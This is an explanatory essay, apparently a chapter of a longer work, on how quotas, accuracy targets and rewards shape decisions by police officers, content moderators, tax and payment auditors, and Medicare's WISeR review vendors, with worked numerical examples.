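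The improvement came from making fewer stops. Across the models, the estimated immediate drop ranged from about 30 to 120 weapon stops a day, with no clear change in the number that found a weapon. On average, three or four of every 100 stops found one, so the stops that officers gave up must have been much less productive than average, as in the small-town example.

Mummolo interviewed six officers to find out why. Several thought supervisors would now examine their reasons for stopping people and punish them for bad stops. "They're really watching us now," one recalled thinking. Some avoided stopping people unless they saw something highly incriminating. Officers still had reason to look for guns, because seizing one is among the most prestigious things a New York officer can do.

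The improvement doesn't seem to come from officers hiding their failures, for example by recording an unsuccessful weapon stop as a suspected robbery. Stops for other suspected crimes also fell, and the share of those stops that turned up weapons hardly changed. Uniformed officers, for whom leaving a stop unrecorded would be riskier, showed the same improvement as the rest. Homicides didn't jump after the order. The number of weapons found did fall in later years, and Mummolo can't rule out that the order contributed. There is also no evidence that the order removed the racial gap in hit rates.

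The order did not change any required number of stops, so it doesn't directly test the effect of a quota. A closer test came earlier, in 2012, when stops fell sharply, possibly because supervisors had relaxed their demands as public criticism grew. The hit rate stayed about the same, though it should have risen if officers had been dropping their least promising stops. Mummolo concludes that ending the alleged quota without the new reporting rule would not have raised the hit rate. This inference rests on one year, but it suggests that officers who are free to stop fewer people don't automatically get better at choosing whom to stop.

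### The fall in stops in 2020

Abrams and colleagues studied a larger and more sudden fall in stops. After the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed, pedestrian stops fell by 44% in Chicago and 74% in Philadelphia. The researchers compared the change in hit rates with the change over the same weeks in earlier years.

| Change in hit rate (percentage points) | Chicago | Philadelphia |
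|---|---|---|
| Guns, pedestrian frisks | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Guns, vehicle searches | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Any contraband, vehicle searches | +3.3 | +4.4 |

Seven of the study's eight estimates were positive, but only three were statistically significant. The exception was in Philadelphia, where the rate at which police found contraband of any kind when frisking pedestrians fell slightly.

The average hit rate for guns in Philadelphia's pedestrian frisks was about 1.8%, so officers would find 18 guns in 1,000 frisks. Frisks fell by 74%, and in the remaining 260, at a hit rate of 3.1%, officers would find about eight guns. The 740 frisks they no longer made would therefore have produced about 10 guns, a hit rate of 1.4%. By this rough estimate, those frisks were a little less likely than average to turn up a gun.

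In Chicago, the increase in the hit rate is too large for better selection alone to explain. The average hit rate there was 2.7%, and pedestrian frisks fell by 39%. Even if officers had stopped making only those frisks that would have found nothing, the rate would have risen to about 4.4%, but an increase of 2.6 points implies 5.3%. Chance may account for the difference, or more people may have been carrying guns, since violent crime rose in Chicago at the time. Abrams and colleagues checked a part of the city where violent crime hadn't risen substantially and still found higher hit rates.

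The drop in stops when the COVID-19 pandemic began gives a less clear result. Officers frisked a larger share of the people they stopped, and far fewer people were on the streets, so the periods before and after the drop are hard to compare.

Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, found a similar pattern over a longer period, using stop records from 16 large US cities for 2019 to 2023. As frisks fell, the hit rate for guns rose in almost every city, but the rate for contraband overall, which is mostly drugs, changed little. This may be because the law allows a frisk only when an officer suspects a weapon, so officers concentrate on finding guns. The study is descriptive, so other changes over those years could have affected the rates.

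Officers in these cities made fewer stops in 2020 because of protests and disease, not because any city dropped a quota. The protests and disease also affected officers' morale, their other duties and the people they met. The results support the idea that marginal stops are usually less productive, but they don't show how many stops a target adds. Comparisons between officers are also mixed. Abrams and colleagues describe a study of Texas highway troopers in which those who searched more often had about the same hit rate as those who searched less. The troopers who searched most may have been better at searching.

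### Invented stops and tickets

An officer can also meet a target without stopping anyone. Connecticut's state police found in 2018 that four troopers had entered hundreds of traffic tickets for stops that never happened. Hearst's Connecticut newspapers, which revealed the case in 2022, reported that the troopers wanted to look productive and win favour with their supervisors.

Investigators disagree about how common the practice was. In 2023, auditors at the University of Connecticut concluded that troopers had probably falsified at least 25,966 ticket records between 2014 and 2021. An independent investigation published in 2024 blamed carelessness and data errors for most of the suspect records and found only a few troopers who might have invented tickets on purpose.

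Invented tickets can do harm even though no driver pays them. Connecticut uses ticket records to look for racial profiling, and the records suspected of being false listed drivers as white more often than genuine tickets did, so they could have hidden a real racial disparity.

Invented stops can also distort a hit rate. Suppose officers make 100 real stops, find five weapons, and report another 100 invented stops with no weapon found. The recorded hit rate is 2.5%. If they start reporting only real stops, the recorded rate doubles to 5%, although they are no better at choosing whom to stop. Mummolo considered whether this could explain the jump in New York and found evidence against it.

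### What happened after states banned quotas

At least 22 US states have restricted police quotas. These laws have unusually broad support. Ossei-Owusu notes that liberals, conservatives, libertarians and police unions have all criticised quotas. Edwards and Rushin tested whether the laws changed what officers do.

Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee introduced or tightened bans on ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015. The researchers compared how ticketing by these states' highway patrols changed after the bans with how it changed in six states without a ban, including Washington, where Reeves's troopers had targets throughout. The data covered more than 32 million traffic stops.

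There was no sign that the bans reduced ticketing. About 44% of stops ended in a ticket, and this share rose by 5–7 percentage points relative to the other states after the bans. Monthly tickets per county also rose, by between 54 and 391 depending on the method. Because these estimates vary so much, the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

The quality of stops may have improved. In Illinois and Rhode Island, the only two of the four states with suitable data, the share of stops that turned up contraband rose by 0.3–0.5 percentage points relative to the comparison states, a large increase compared with the average of 0.57%. Edwards and Rushin suggest that officers without a ticket quota may concentrate on more valuable work. But the share would also rise if officers searched more of the cars they stopped, even if they were no better at choosing which cars to stop.

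In New York City, Edwards and Rushin examined nearly four million pedestrian stops. They had no similar city for comparison, so they looked for changes in the trend. Before the 2010 quota ban, stops were rising by about 27 per precinct each quarter. In the simplest model, they kept rising after the ban by about 18 per quarter, while some other models showed a modest fall. Stops fell sharply only after the large protests of 2012, by about 125 per precinct each quarter in the simplest model. Public pressure and the *Floyd* case probably mattered much more than the ban.

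One of three explanations Edwards and Rushin offer for the weak effect of the bans is that many of the laws are narrow. In Tennessee, supervisors could still count tickets as long as they didn't judge officers solely on them. Michigan banned quotas for tickets but not for stops. In a lawsuit against the police department in Rockford, Michigan, a federal judge found evidence in 2022 that officers had to make a minimum number of traffic stops or face discipline. The department expected at least two stops per ten-hour shift and displayed each officer's statistics in a hallway.

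Enforcement of quota bans is also weak, because it usually depends on an officer or a union going to court, which rarely happens. One union won a case in Sparta, Illinois, where day-shift officers had to earn 82 points a month. A ticket was worth two points and a warning was worth one, and officers could also earn points by appearing in court or working overtime. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the city couldn't count tickets at all, but departments in Illinois can still count stops and arrests.

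The remaining explanation is that a quota can lead some officers to write fewer tickets than they otherwise would. Edwards and Rushin imagine a department in which the most active quarter of officers write about 20 tickets a month and the least active quarter write fewer than two. A quota of 25 would push nearly everyone to write more, but a quota of five would affect mainly the least active officers, and the most active might slow down once they had reached it. If the department then dropped the quota and posted everyone's numbers on a wall instead, officers would no longer know how many tickets were enough, so they might compete and the total could rise. New Jersey tried to prevent this in 2021 by banning departments from using ticket and arrest numbers in evaluations or posting them to create competition.

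The records didn't identify individual officers, so Edwards and Rushin couldn't check whether the most active ones had changed their behaviour. They also couldn't confirm that all four patrols had used quotas before the bans, so the study is better evidence about the effect of passing a ban than of ending a quota.

### The case for activity targets

The main argument for targets is that supervisors can't see most police work. A Washington State Patrol trooper spends a ten-hour shift largely alone, and an empty record could mean idleness or a quiet road. The Patrol's leaders told state legislators that they needed some numerical measure to give troopers feedback and make sure they were doing the right things. The number of collisions depends too much on luck to show how hard one trooper is working.

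Reeves's results partly support them, since troopers do respond to the targets. Several studies that Reeves cites also find that traffic enforcement reduces collisions, so more of it can be worthwhile even if the average ticket is for a less serious violation. Reeves doesn't recommend abolishing the targets. Troopers differed much more than locations did in how they traded enforcement against other work, and Reeves estimates that assigning troopers to more suitable places would reduce the harm while keeping the targets.

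This argument is weaker for stops of pedestrians. Abrams and colleagues found no evidence that stops and frisks reduced crime in the short run, and crime in Philadelphia fell after the police cut them back. A useless pedestrian stop also burdens the person more than a warning about a faulty light, because it can involve a physical search. To check whether officers are working, a department could count answered calls and finished reports as well as stops, although officers would then have a reason to neglect whatever it didn't count.

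In May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, told Fox News that the administration was aiming for at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had reported 66,463 arrests in the administration's first 100 days, or about 665 a day. That summer, government lawyers told a federal appeals court that ICE and its field offices had no arrest quota. Whether or not the figure was an official quota, an agency trying to make more than four times as many arrests would probably have to arrest many people it had less reason to look for.

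## How accuracy scores and deadlines shape content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Unlike police officers with activity targets, they usually get credit for a decision whether they remove a post or leave it up. Many work for outside contractors, under both a volume target and an agreement target.

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes this arrangement at Cognizant, a contractor that reviewed posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when the number fell into the 200s. Each week Facebook picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions at random. A second Cognizant employee, the quality checker, judged those posts again, and Facebook staff rechecked some of the checker's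 decisions. The "accuracy" score was the share of decisions on which they agreed. The target was 95%, and a moderator who fell below it could lose the job.

### Predicting the checker's verdict

Suppose a platform bans threats of violence, and a user writes, "I'll kill my brother if he eats the last dumpling." The moderator reads this as a joke that the rule allows, but knows that the checker removes almost anything containing the word "kill". If the moderator leaves the post up and the checker sees it, the moderator will probably lose a point, so removing it is safest.

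Suppose the queue holds 1,000 posts. The moderator and the checker both get 900 of them right. The other 100 are unclear, like the dumpling post. The rule allows 80 of these and bans 20, but the moderator can't tell which and thinks each one is probably allowed. The checker would remove 70 of the 100.

| What the moderator does with the unclear posts | Agreement with the checker | Correct under the rule |
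|---|---|---|
| Leaves them all up | 93% | 98% |
| Removes them all | 97% | 92% |

Only the moderator who removes all the unclear posts meets a 95% target for agreement with the checker. Removing them raises agreement by four percentage points but lowers correctness by six. The checker removes 70 of the unclear posts although only 20 break the rule, so the score counts at least 50 wrongful removals as accurate. Miguel complained about the same problem with missed violations, because a moderator's decision to allow an obvious heroin sale counts as correct if the checker also allows it.

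An agreement target moves moderators towards the checker's threshold, which may be more lenient than their own, so it can lead them to remove less. In Phoenix, a removal also counted as an error if the moderator gave the wrong reason. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the checker will remove a post, and a moderator who also removes it has a 60% chance of picking the same reason. Removing the post would then be counted as correct 36% of the time, and leaving it up 40% of the time.

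Like accuracy, high agreement doesn't rule out rubber-stamping when few posts break the rules.

There is a good case for agreement targets. Facebook had faced criticism both for spreading hate speech during the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and for removing an excerpt from the Declaration of Independence. A target rejection rate would push moderators towards either leaving up harmful posts or removing acceptable ones, while an agreement target can penalise both mistakes. Users also reasonably want the same verdict whoever reviews their post. If the checker knows the rules better than the moderator, trying to predict the checker's decisions can help the moderator learn the job.

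But the right answer was often unclear to everyone. Former moderators told Newton that after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told them to remove a video, then told them a few hours later to leave it up. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* describes how moderators working for contractors removed a famous nude photo of the actor Burt Reynolds, as Facebook's rules required. Facebook told the media the next day that the removals were a mistake, but took four more days to tell the moderators.

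### Small samples and appeals

A weekly score based on 50 posts is noisy, since three disagreements with the checker are enough to lower it to 94%, below a 95% target. A moderator who agrees with the checker 97% of the time in the long run would still miss that target in about 19% of weeks. One who agrees 92% of the time, roughly the Phoenix site's overall score when Newton was writing, would miss it in about 77% of weeks.

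Moderators could appeal to the checker, which they called "getting the point back". If the checker marked five of 60 decisions wrong, the moderator scored 91.7%, and winning back two of them raised the score to exactly 95%. Some of these appeals surely corrected checkers' mistakes, but moderators had no reason to appeal when a checker wrongly agreed with them, so appeals could only raise the score. Cognizant later made moderators get approval from a more experienced colleague before they could appeal.

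Two former checkers told Newton that moderators often lobbied them to change their verdicts, although this was against the rules. One said that moderators had waited in the car park and threatened violence five or six times in a year. Such pressure gives checkers a reason to agree with the moderator, which raises the moderator's accuracy score without improving any decision.

Newton based his account on interviews with a dozen current and former employees, and a Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Other sources confirm that high targets are common. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) reports a 98% target at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. Contractors also use their scores in advertising. TELUS Digital's *Strengthening a global social media giant’s brand reputation* gives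 an average accuracy score of 89%. TaskUs' *Refining Community Policy to Ensure Excellent Content Moderation on Social Media Platforms* lists an accuracy score of 82% and a separate "quality score" of 92%, so how good a contractor's work looks can depend heavily on which score it reports.

### Speed and the number of clicks

More recently, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15–20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Their employers also expected at least 95% accuracy, the researchers write in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025).

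One moderator could remove a post in two steps but needed four to "de-rank" it, or make it less visible. To save time, she skipped posts that needed de-ranking, such as impersonations, and they often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The university adds that moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such posts altogether. Time pressure can therefore lead moderators to miss problem posts or to remove too many, depending on whether they can skip a post. A supervisor told another moderator to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile, and the researchers watched that moderator delete the words without considering the context.

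The pace may be even faster elsewhere. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a report on working conditions, describes moderators in Colombia and Kenya who had 7–12 seconds per case and reviewed 700–1,000 cases per shift. Reviewing 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take less than three and a half hours, so the 7–12 seconds may be the time allowed per case rather than the average over a shift. Employers could also withhold bonuses, which made up as much as 70% of some workers' pay.

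The researchers in India saw some of these shortcuts on shared screens, which is stronger evidence than a worker's recollection. But 16 interviews can't show how many verdicts the targets changed. The patent studies followed the same examiners as their time allowance fell, while most of the evidence on moderators comes from people describing their own work.

### Germany's NetzDG

Legal penalties can create an unstated target rejection rate. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took effect on 1 January 2018, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to decide most other complaints within a week. Echikson and Knodt (2018) explain in *Germany's NetzDG* that platforms could be fined up to €50 million for systematically failing to do so, but faced no penalty for removing legal posts.

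If a platform expects to lose 50 times as much by leaving up an illegal post as by annoying a user by removing a legal one, it should remove any post with more than about a 2% chance of being illegal. The real incentive to remove posts was weaker because the law did not impose fines for isolated mistakes.

Before the law, a youth protection organisation reported about 200 illegal posts to each of three platforms. YouTube removed 90% of them, but Facebook removed only 39% and Twitter 1%, which gave the government a reason to act.

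According to the first figures under the law, platforms removed less than a third of the content people complained about. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of the posts in NetzDG complaints and Twitter removed 10.8%. YouTube removed 58,297 items after 214,827 complaints, or 27%, according to World Socialist Web Site (2018). Echikson and Knodt concluded that the law had not forced platforms to "take down, ask later".

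But low removal rates are weak evidence against over-removal. If only 5% of the posts people complained about were illegal, a platform that removed 21% of them would have removed at least three legal posts for every illegal one. The figures also leave out most of Facebook's moderation. Facebook received only 1,704 NetzDG complaints, partly because its complaint form was hard to use, and it preferred to remove posts under its own worldwide rules. If the law made Facebook more cautious, that could have affected those removals instead.

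The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) gives the main evidence for over-removal. The think tank, which campaigns for free speech, collected nearly 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023. It tracked which comments disappeared within two weeks and had legal experts assess them. The last column in this table combines the report's figures.

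| | Comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were legal | Legal comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |

The think tank suggests that platforms' fear of fines could explain why a high share of the comments deleted in Germany were legal. But on Facebook, the German pages lost only about half as many legal comments per 1,000 as the French ones. The German share is high mainly because very few of the deleted comments were illegal. The YouTube figures fit the think tank's explanation better, since the German channels lost the most legal comments.

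Neither comparison isolates the effect of NetzDG. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the comment's author had deleted a comment. Legal comments can also be deleted because they are spam or break the platform's own rules, although over half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion. An earlier study of five media pages in Denmark, where NetzDG didn't apply, found that 98.9% of deleted comments were legal, about the same as on the German YouTube channels. NetzDG gave platforms a reason to remove too much, but these studies don't establish how much the platforms removed because of it.

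The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced NetzDG, applying to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to others from February 2024. The Act sets no 24-hour deadline, and it requires platforms to give reasons for removals and let users challenge them, so wrongful removals now have legal consequences. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, still argues that vague law and reliance on AI will lead platforms to remove too many lawful posts.

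The Act also requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that it does not specify who decides the right answers. A platform could therefore report how often its software agrees with its own moderators, which would hide any mistakes the software and moderators share.

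### Meta's higher threshold

Moderators will always make some errors, so a platform has to choose "which kinds of errors should be preferred", as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek puts it in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022). In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals. It estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large-scale spam attacks.

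Meta switched off some error-prone automated systems and required more confidence before its other systems removed a post. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report posts first. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter. By the next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), they had fallen by more than 75%.

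Much of the drop in mistakes probably came from removing less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. If a platform halves its removals and the same share are wrong, its mistakes also halve, even though it may be no better at telling which posts break the rules.

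A better measure is what Meta calls precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. If wrongful removals fell from 15% to 9% of all removals, that alone would cut the number of mistakes by 40%. A 75% cut would also require Meta to remove about 58% fewer posts. This estimate is rough because it applies worldwide precision figures to mistakes in the United States.

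Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. According to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, that still amounted to over 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

Meta tracks what its systems miss by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Prevalence changed little in most categories, but it rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

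| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violent posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

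Meta said its efforts to reduce mistakes had also caused prevalence to rise in the second quarter of 2025. But not all of the threefold rise since 2024 came from the threshold, because the people measuring prevalence also changed how they judged posts.

An outside study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a larger change in violent threats. The group analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the policy change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

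The AI models that classified the comments were right only about 79% of the time, so the counts are rough. Those errors alone would not produce a fourfold rise unless they became much more common after the change. A bigger problem is that a new president took office the same month as Meta's announcement, which could have made political comments angrier. Meta disputes the group's conclusions, according to Particle News' *Meta moderation rollback linked to surge in threats against US lawmakers*.

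Distinguishing violating posts from permitted ones more accurately could reduce both kinds of error. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity that its other systems had missed, and the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Overall precision stayed at about 91%, so Meta doesn't seem to have achieved this just by removing more posts indiscriminately. But Meta had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). If the models that measure prevalence make the same mistakes as the models that remove posts, the prevalence figures won't reveal them.

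## How rewards for findings shape tax and payment audits

Meta had to decide how many mistakes of each kind it would accept. A buyer of factory parts can settle a similar question in advance with acceptance sampling. The buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and refuses the batch only if the sample contains more than a set number of defects. The US military used this method in the Second World War for bullets, which nobody can test without firing them. Its tables later became the international standard ISO 2859, according to SQC Online, a quality-control site.

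### A sampling plan with numbers

CQE Academy, which trains quality engineers, describes a plan in which the buyer checks 60 parts and accepts the batch if at most one is defective. If p is the defect rate in a large batch, the chance of accepting it is:

P(accept) = (1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹

The first term is the chance of finding no defects, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. With a defect rate of 1%, they come to 54.7% and 33.2%, so the buyer accepts about 88% of such batches and refuses 12%.

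| Defect rate in the batch | Chance that the batch fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% |

The plan sets how many parts the inspector checks and how many defects will cause a batch to be rejected, but it doesn't set the rejection rate. A supplier whose parts are all sound never has a batch rejected, although it could under a quota.

Leaving the rejection rate unfixed also gives suppliers a reason to improve. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, points out that returned batches are costly, so suppliers will try to meet the agreed standard. Under a quota, better parts would not reduce the total number of rejections, though a supplier could still gain by making better parts than its rivals.

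If the contract allows 1% defects, the plan wrongly rejects 12% of batches exactly at that limit and wrongly accepts 19% of batches with 5% defects. Checking more parts reduces both errors. With a sample of 200 and a limit of four defects, they fall to about 5% and 3%. Some plans check more parts only when the first sample is inconclusive. Under one US regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, inspectors first check 228 containers. They accept the lot if they find no defects, reject it if they find three or more, and otherwise check another 288 before deciding.

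### Random audits and risk-based audits

Tax offices, too, audit random samples to estimate the defect rate. To find offenders, they also run risk-based audits of people who look suspicious.

Suppose 100,000 people file tax returns and 10,000 of them understate their income. Auditors check 1,000 returns at random and find about 100 false ones. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the tax office can estimate that 8–12% of all returns are false. Software then picks the 1,000 most suspicious returns, and auditors find that 600 are false. The software is good at finding false returns, but the 60% rate in its selection is six times the rate among all returns. By themselves, these 1,000 audits show only that at least 600 of the 100,000 returns are false and at least 400 are not.

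The hit rate can rise even while taxpayers become more honest. If only 5,000 returns were false the next year, but better software helped auditors find 700 of them, the hit rate would rise to 70% although the defect rate had halved.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does both random and risk-based audits. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, and the IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formulas that score other returns for risk. Most IRS audits are risk-based. The Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2025), reports that the IRS monitored productivity in its large-business division to make sure it selected "the most productive returns".

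The IRS also changes whom it audits. In the 2024 fiscal year, audits of taxpayers with incomes above $400,000 rose from roughly 35,000 to 58,000, while audits of other taxpayers fell, according to Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site. Audits of both groups fell in 2025, when audit and collection staff dropped from 27,217 to 19,612. If the hit rate changed over those years, that could simply be because the IRS was auditing different people.

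Inspections of accounting firms raise the same problem. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks some of the firms' audits of listed companies. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. A deficiency means that the firm approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right.

The board's inspectors choose most audits for their risk and only some at random, so 39% probably overstates the rate for company audits as a whole. The drop also doesn't prove that firms improved, because a change in the mix of firms inspected could change the overall rate. The board inspects the largest firms every year but many small ones only every three years, and the rate for the four largest US firms was 20% in 2024. A trend based only on the randomly chosen audits would be easier to interpret,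 if there were enough of them.

### Why the IRS can't judge employees by enforcement results

An agency can select tax returns likely to yield more tax without rewarding individual auditors for what they find. During three days of Senate Finance Committee hearings in September 1997, taxpayers described ruinous treatment by the IRS. Some IRS employees testified from behind screens that managers pressed staff for results. The agency had been ranking its district offices by enforcement results, and its acting head apologised and suspended the rankings.

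A 1988 law had already banned such quotas but, like many state bans on police quotas, it was narrow. It covered only collection staff and their immediate supervisors. Congress replaced it with section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, which applies to all employees who use judgment in enforcing tax law. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) describes three main rules:

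- Managers may not evaluate these employees by enforcement results, such as the tax they assess, the property they seize or the fraud cases they refer. They may not even suggest a goal for such results.
- Managers must rate all IRS employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly.
- Supervisors must certify every quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results in a forbidden way.

The law rules out a minimum level of rejections, but a manager may still examine a particular case and judge whether the employee made a sensible decision.

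IRS enforcement fell steeply at about the same time, from about 10,000 property seizures in fiscal year 1997 to fewer than 200 in 1999. Section 1204 was only one possible cause, because the same act also added steps before a seizure and listed kinds of misconduct for which employees would be fired. Some of the earlier seizures were presumably unjustified, but it is hard to believe that 98% were. GAO investigators also failed to substantiate some of the most dramatic allegations against the IRS. Employees who once had a reason to seize too much may then have had a reason to avoid almost all seizures.

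TIGTA checks compliance with section 1204 every year. It found 12 violations of the ban on using enforcement results in its review for the 2021 fiscal year, 13 for 2022 and seven for 2023. The latest review, published in September 2025, found none.

That is encouraging, but the review covered only three units, which have about a tenth of the 37,062 employees subject to the ban. It left out the division for small businesses and the self-employed, which has half of those employees. TIGTA searched 3,598 evaluation files for risky words and phrases, then read the 441 documents that contained any. This search would miss a manager who used other words or who demanded results in conversation.

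TIGTA used a random sample to check whether managers followed the rule on fair treatment. In 29 of 142 cases (20%), managers had failed to keep the required form or get it properly signed. That rate suggests about 1,000 such failures among the 4,799 employees in these units. TIGTA also found that 17 managers had missed at least one quarterly certification, but the IRS disputed this finding because its policy lets managers certify in a later quarter.

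### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has taken nearly the opposite approach. Since starting a pilot in 2005, it has paid private "recovery auditors" a share of the value of the errors they correct in claims it has already paid. In the national programme, the fee was about 9–12.5% for most kinds of claim.

The auditors also earned a fee for finding that Medicare had paid too little, so in principle they had no reason to favour one kind of error. But overpayments made up about 96% of the money they corrected in the pilot. This may partly be because hospitals have their own reasons to notice when they have charged too little. The auditors also concentrated on expensive claims. If an auditor with a 10% fee decided that a short hospital stay billed at $10,000 should have been outpatient care, Medicare could take back the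 whole payment, which would earn the auditor $1,000.

During the pilot, an auditor could keep the fee if the hospital won only at a later stage of appeal, but in the national programme the auditor had to return it if the hospital won at any stage.

The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that the auditors had found errors in about half the claims they reviewed in the 2010 and 2011 fiscal years. Hospitals and other providers appealed about 6% of the overpayment findings and won 44% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 findings, that means about 60 appeals and 26 reversals. Providers choose which findings to appeal, so the 44% isn't a reliable estimate of how many findings were wrong overall, just as the hit rate of risk-based tax audits isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate across all returns. The number of wrong findings could also be higher than 26 per 1,000, because providers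 may not appeal when it would cost more than the payment is worth.

Appeals then overwhelmed the system. In late 2013, the office that hears appeals stopped assigning most new ones to judges. In 2014, Medicare offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount to drop their appeals over short stays. At the end of that year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced stricter terms for recovery auditors. They would have to wait for their fee until after the second stage of appeal, lose fewer than 10% of cases at the first stage, and show that at least 95% of their decisions were accurate.

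The auditors recovered about $3.7 billion in fiscal year 2013, but less than half a billion dollars a year in 2015 and 2016. The new terms can't explain the whole drop, because CMS had also stopped the auditors from reviewing most short hospital stays. The 2013 total is still the best argument for such fees, since Medicare paid the auditors only when they corrected a payment.

### How WISeR pays for refusals

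In January 2026, CMS extended this kind of pay to reviews done before Medicare pays a claim. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI to help review 13 services in six states that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can request approval in advance (prior authorisation) or treat the patient first and have a vendor review the claim. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of such reviews, while WISeR vendors get a share of the spending they prevent, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

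CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the rules for calculating a vendor's pay. For each refused request that qualifies, the vendor earns:

average cost of the service × (1 − share refused in 2025) × 25% × quality multiplier

The second term stops vendors from earning money for refusals that Medicare's contractors would have made anyway. Suppose an injection costs Medicare $1,000 on average, and contractors refused 10% of claims for it in 2025. A vendor earns $225 for a refusal that isn't overturned and nothing for an approval.

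The quality multiplier is 100% for a quality score of at least 85%, 95% for a score of 60–84%, and 90% for anything lower. Even the worst score therefore reduces the payment only to $202.50, and a vendor can make up the difference with about 11% more refusals.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists stronger safeguards. CMS audits vendors' decisions, and if a vendor performs badly, CMS can withhold all its payment or end its contract. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The vendor bears the cost of every review, gets paid at most once for each patient and service, and loses the payment if the doctor later gets the refusal overturned.

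These rules discourage wrongful refusals only if doctors persist. Suppose a review costs the vendor $40, and the vendor wrongly refuses a $1,000 injection. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the vendor is $40 worse off than if it had approved the injection at once. If the doctor gives up, the vendor gains $225. Wrongful refusals like this are profitable on average unless at least 85% of doctors persist and win. A vendor that fears losing its contract may still avoid them.

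CMS (2025) also promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse. Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington State, likewise promises in *WISeR Model*, its page for doctors, that a physician reviews every refusal. These extra reviews of refusals should make vendors readier to approve, just as extra reviews of allowances made US Patent Office examiners wary of granting patents. But the requirement doesn't show how often clinicians disagree with the software, and the vendor earns more when they agree to refuse.

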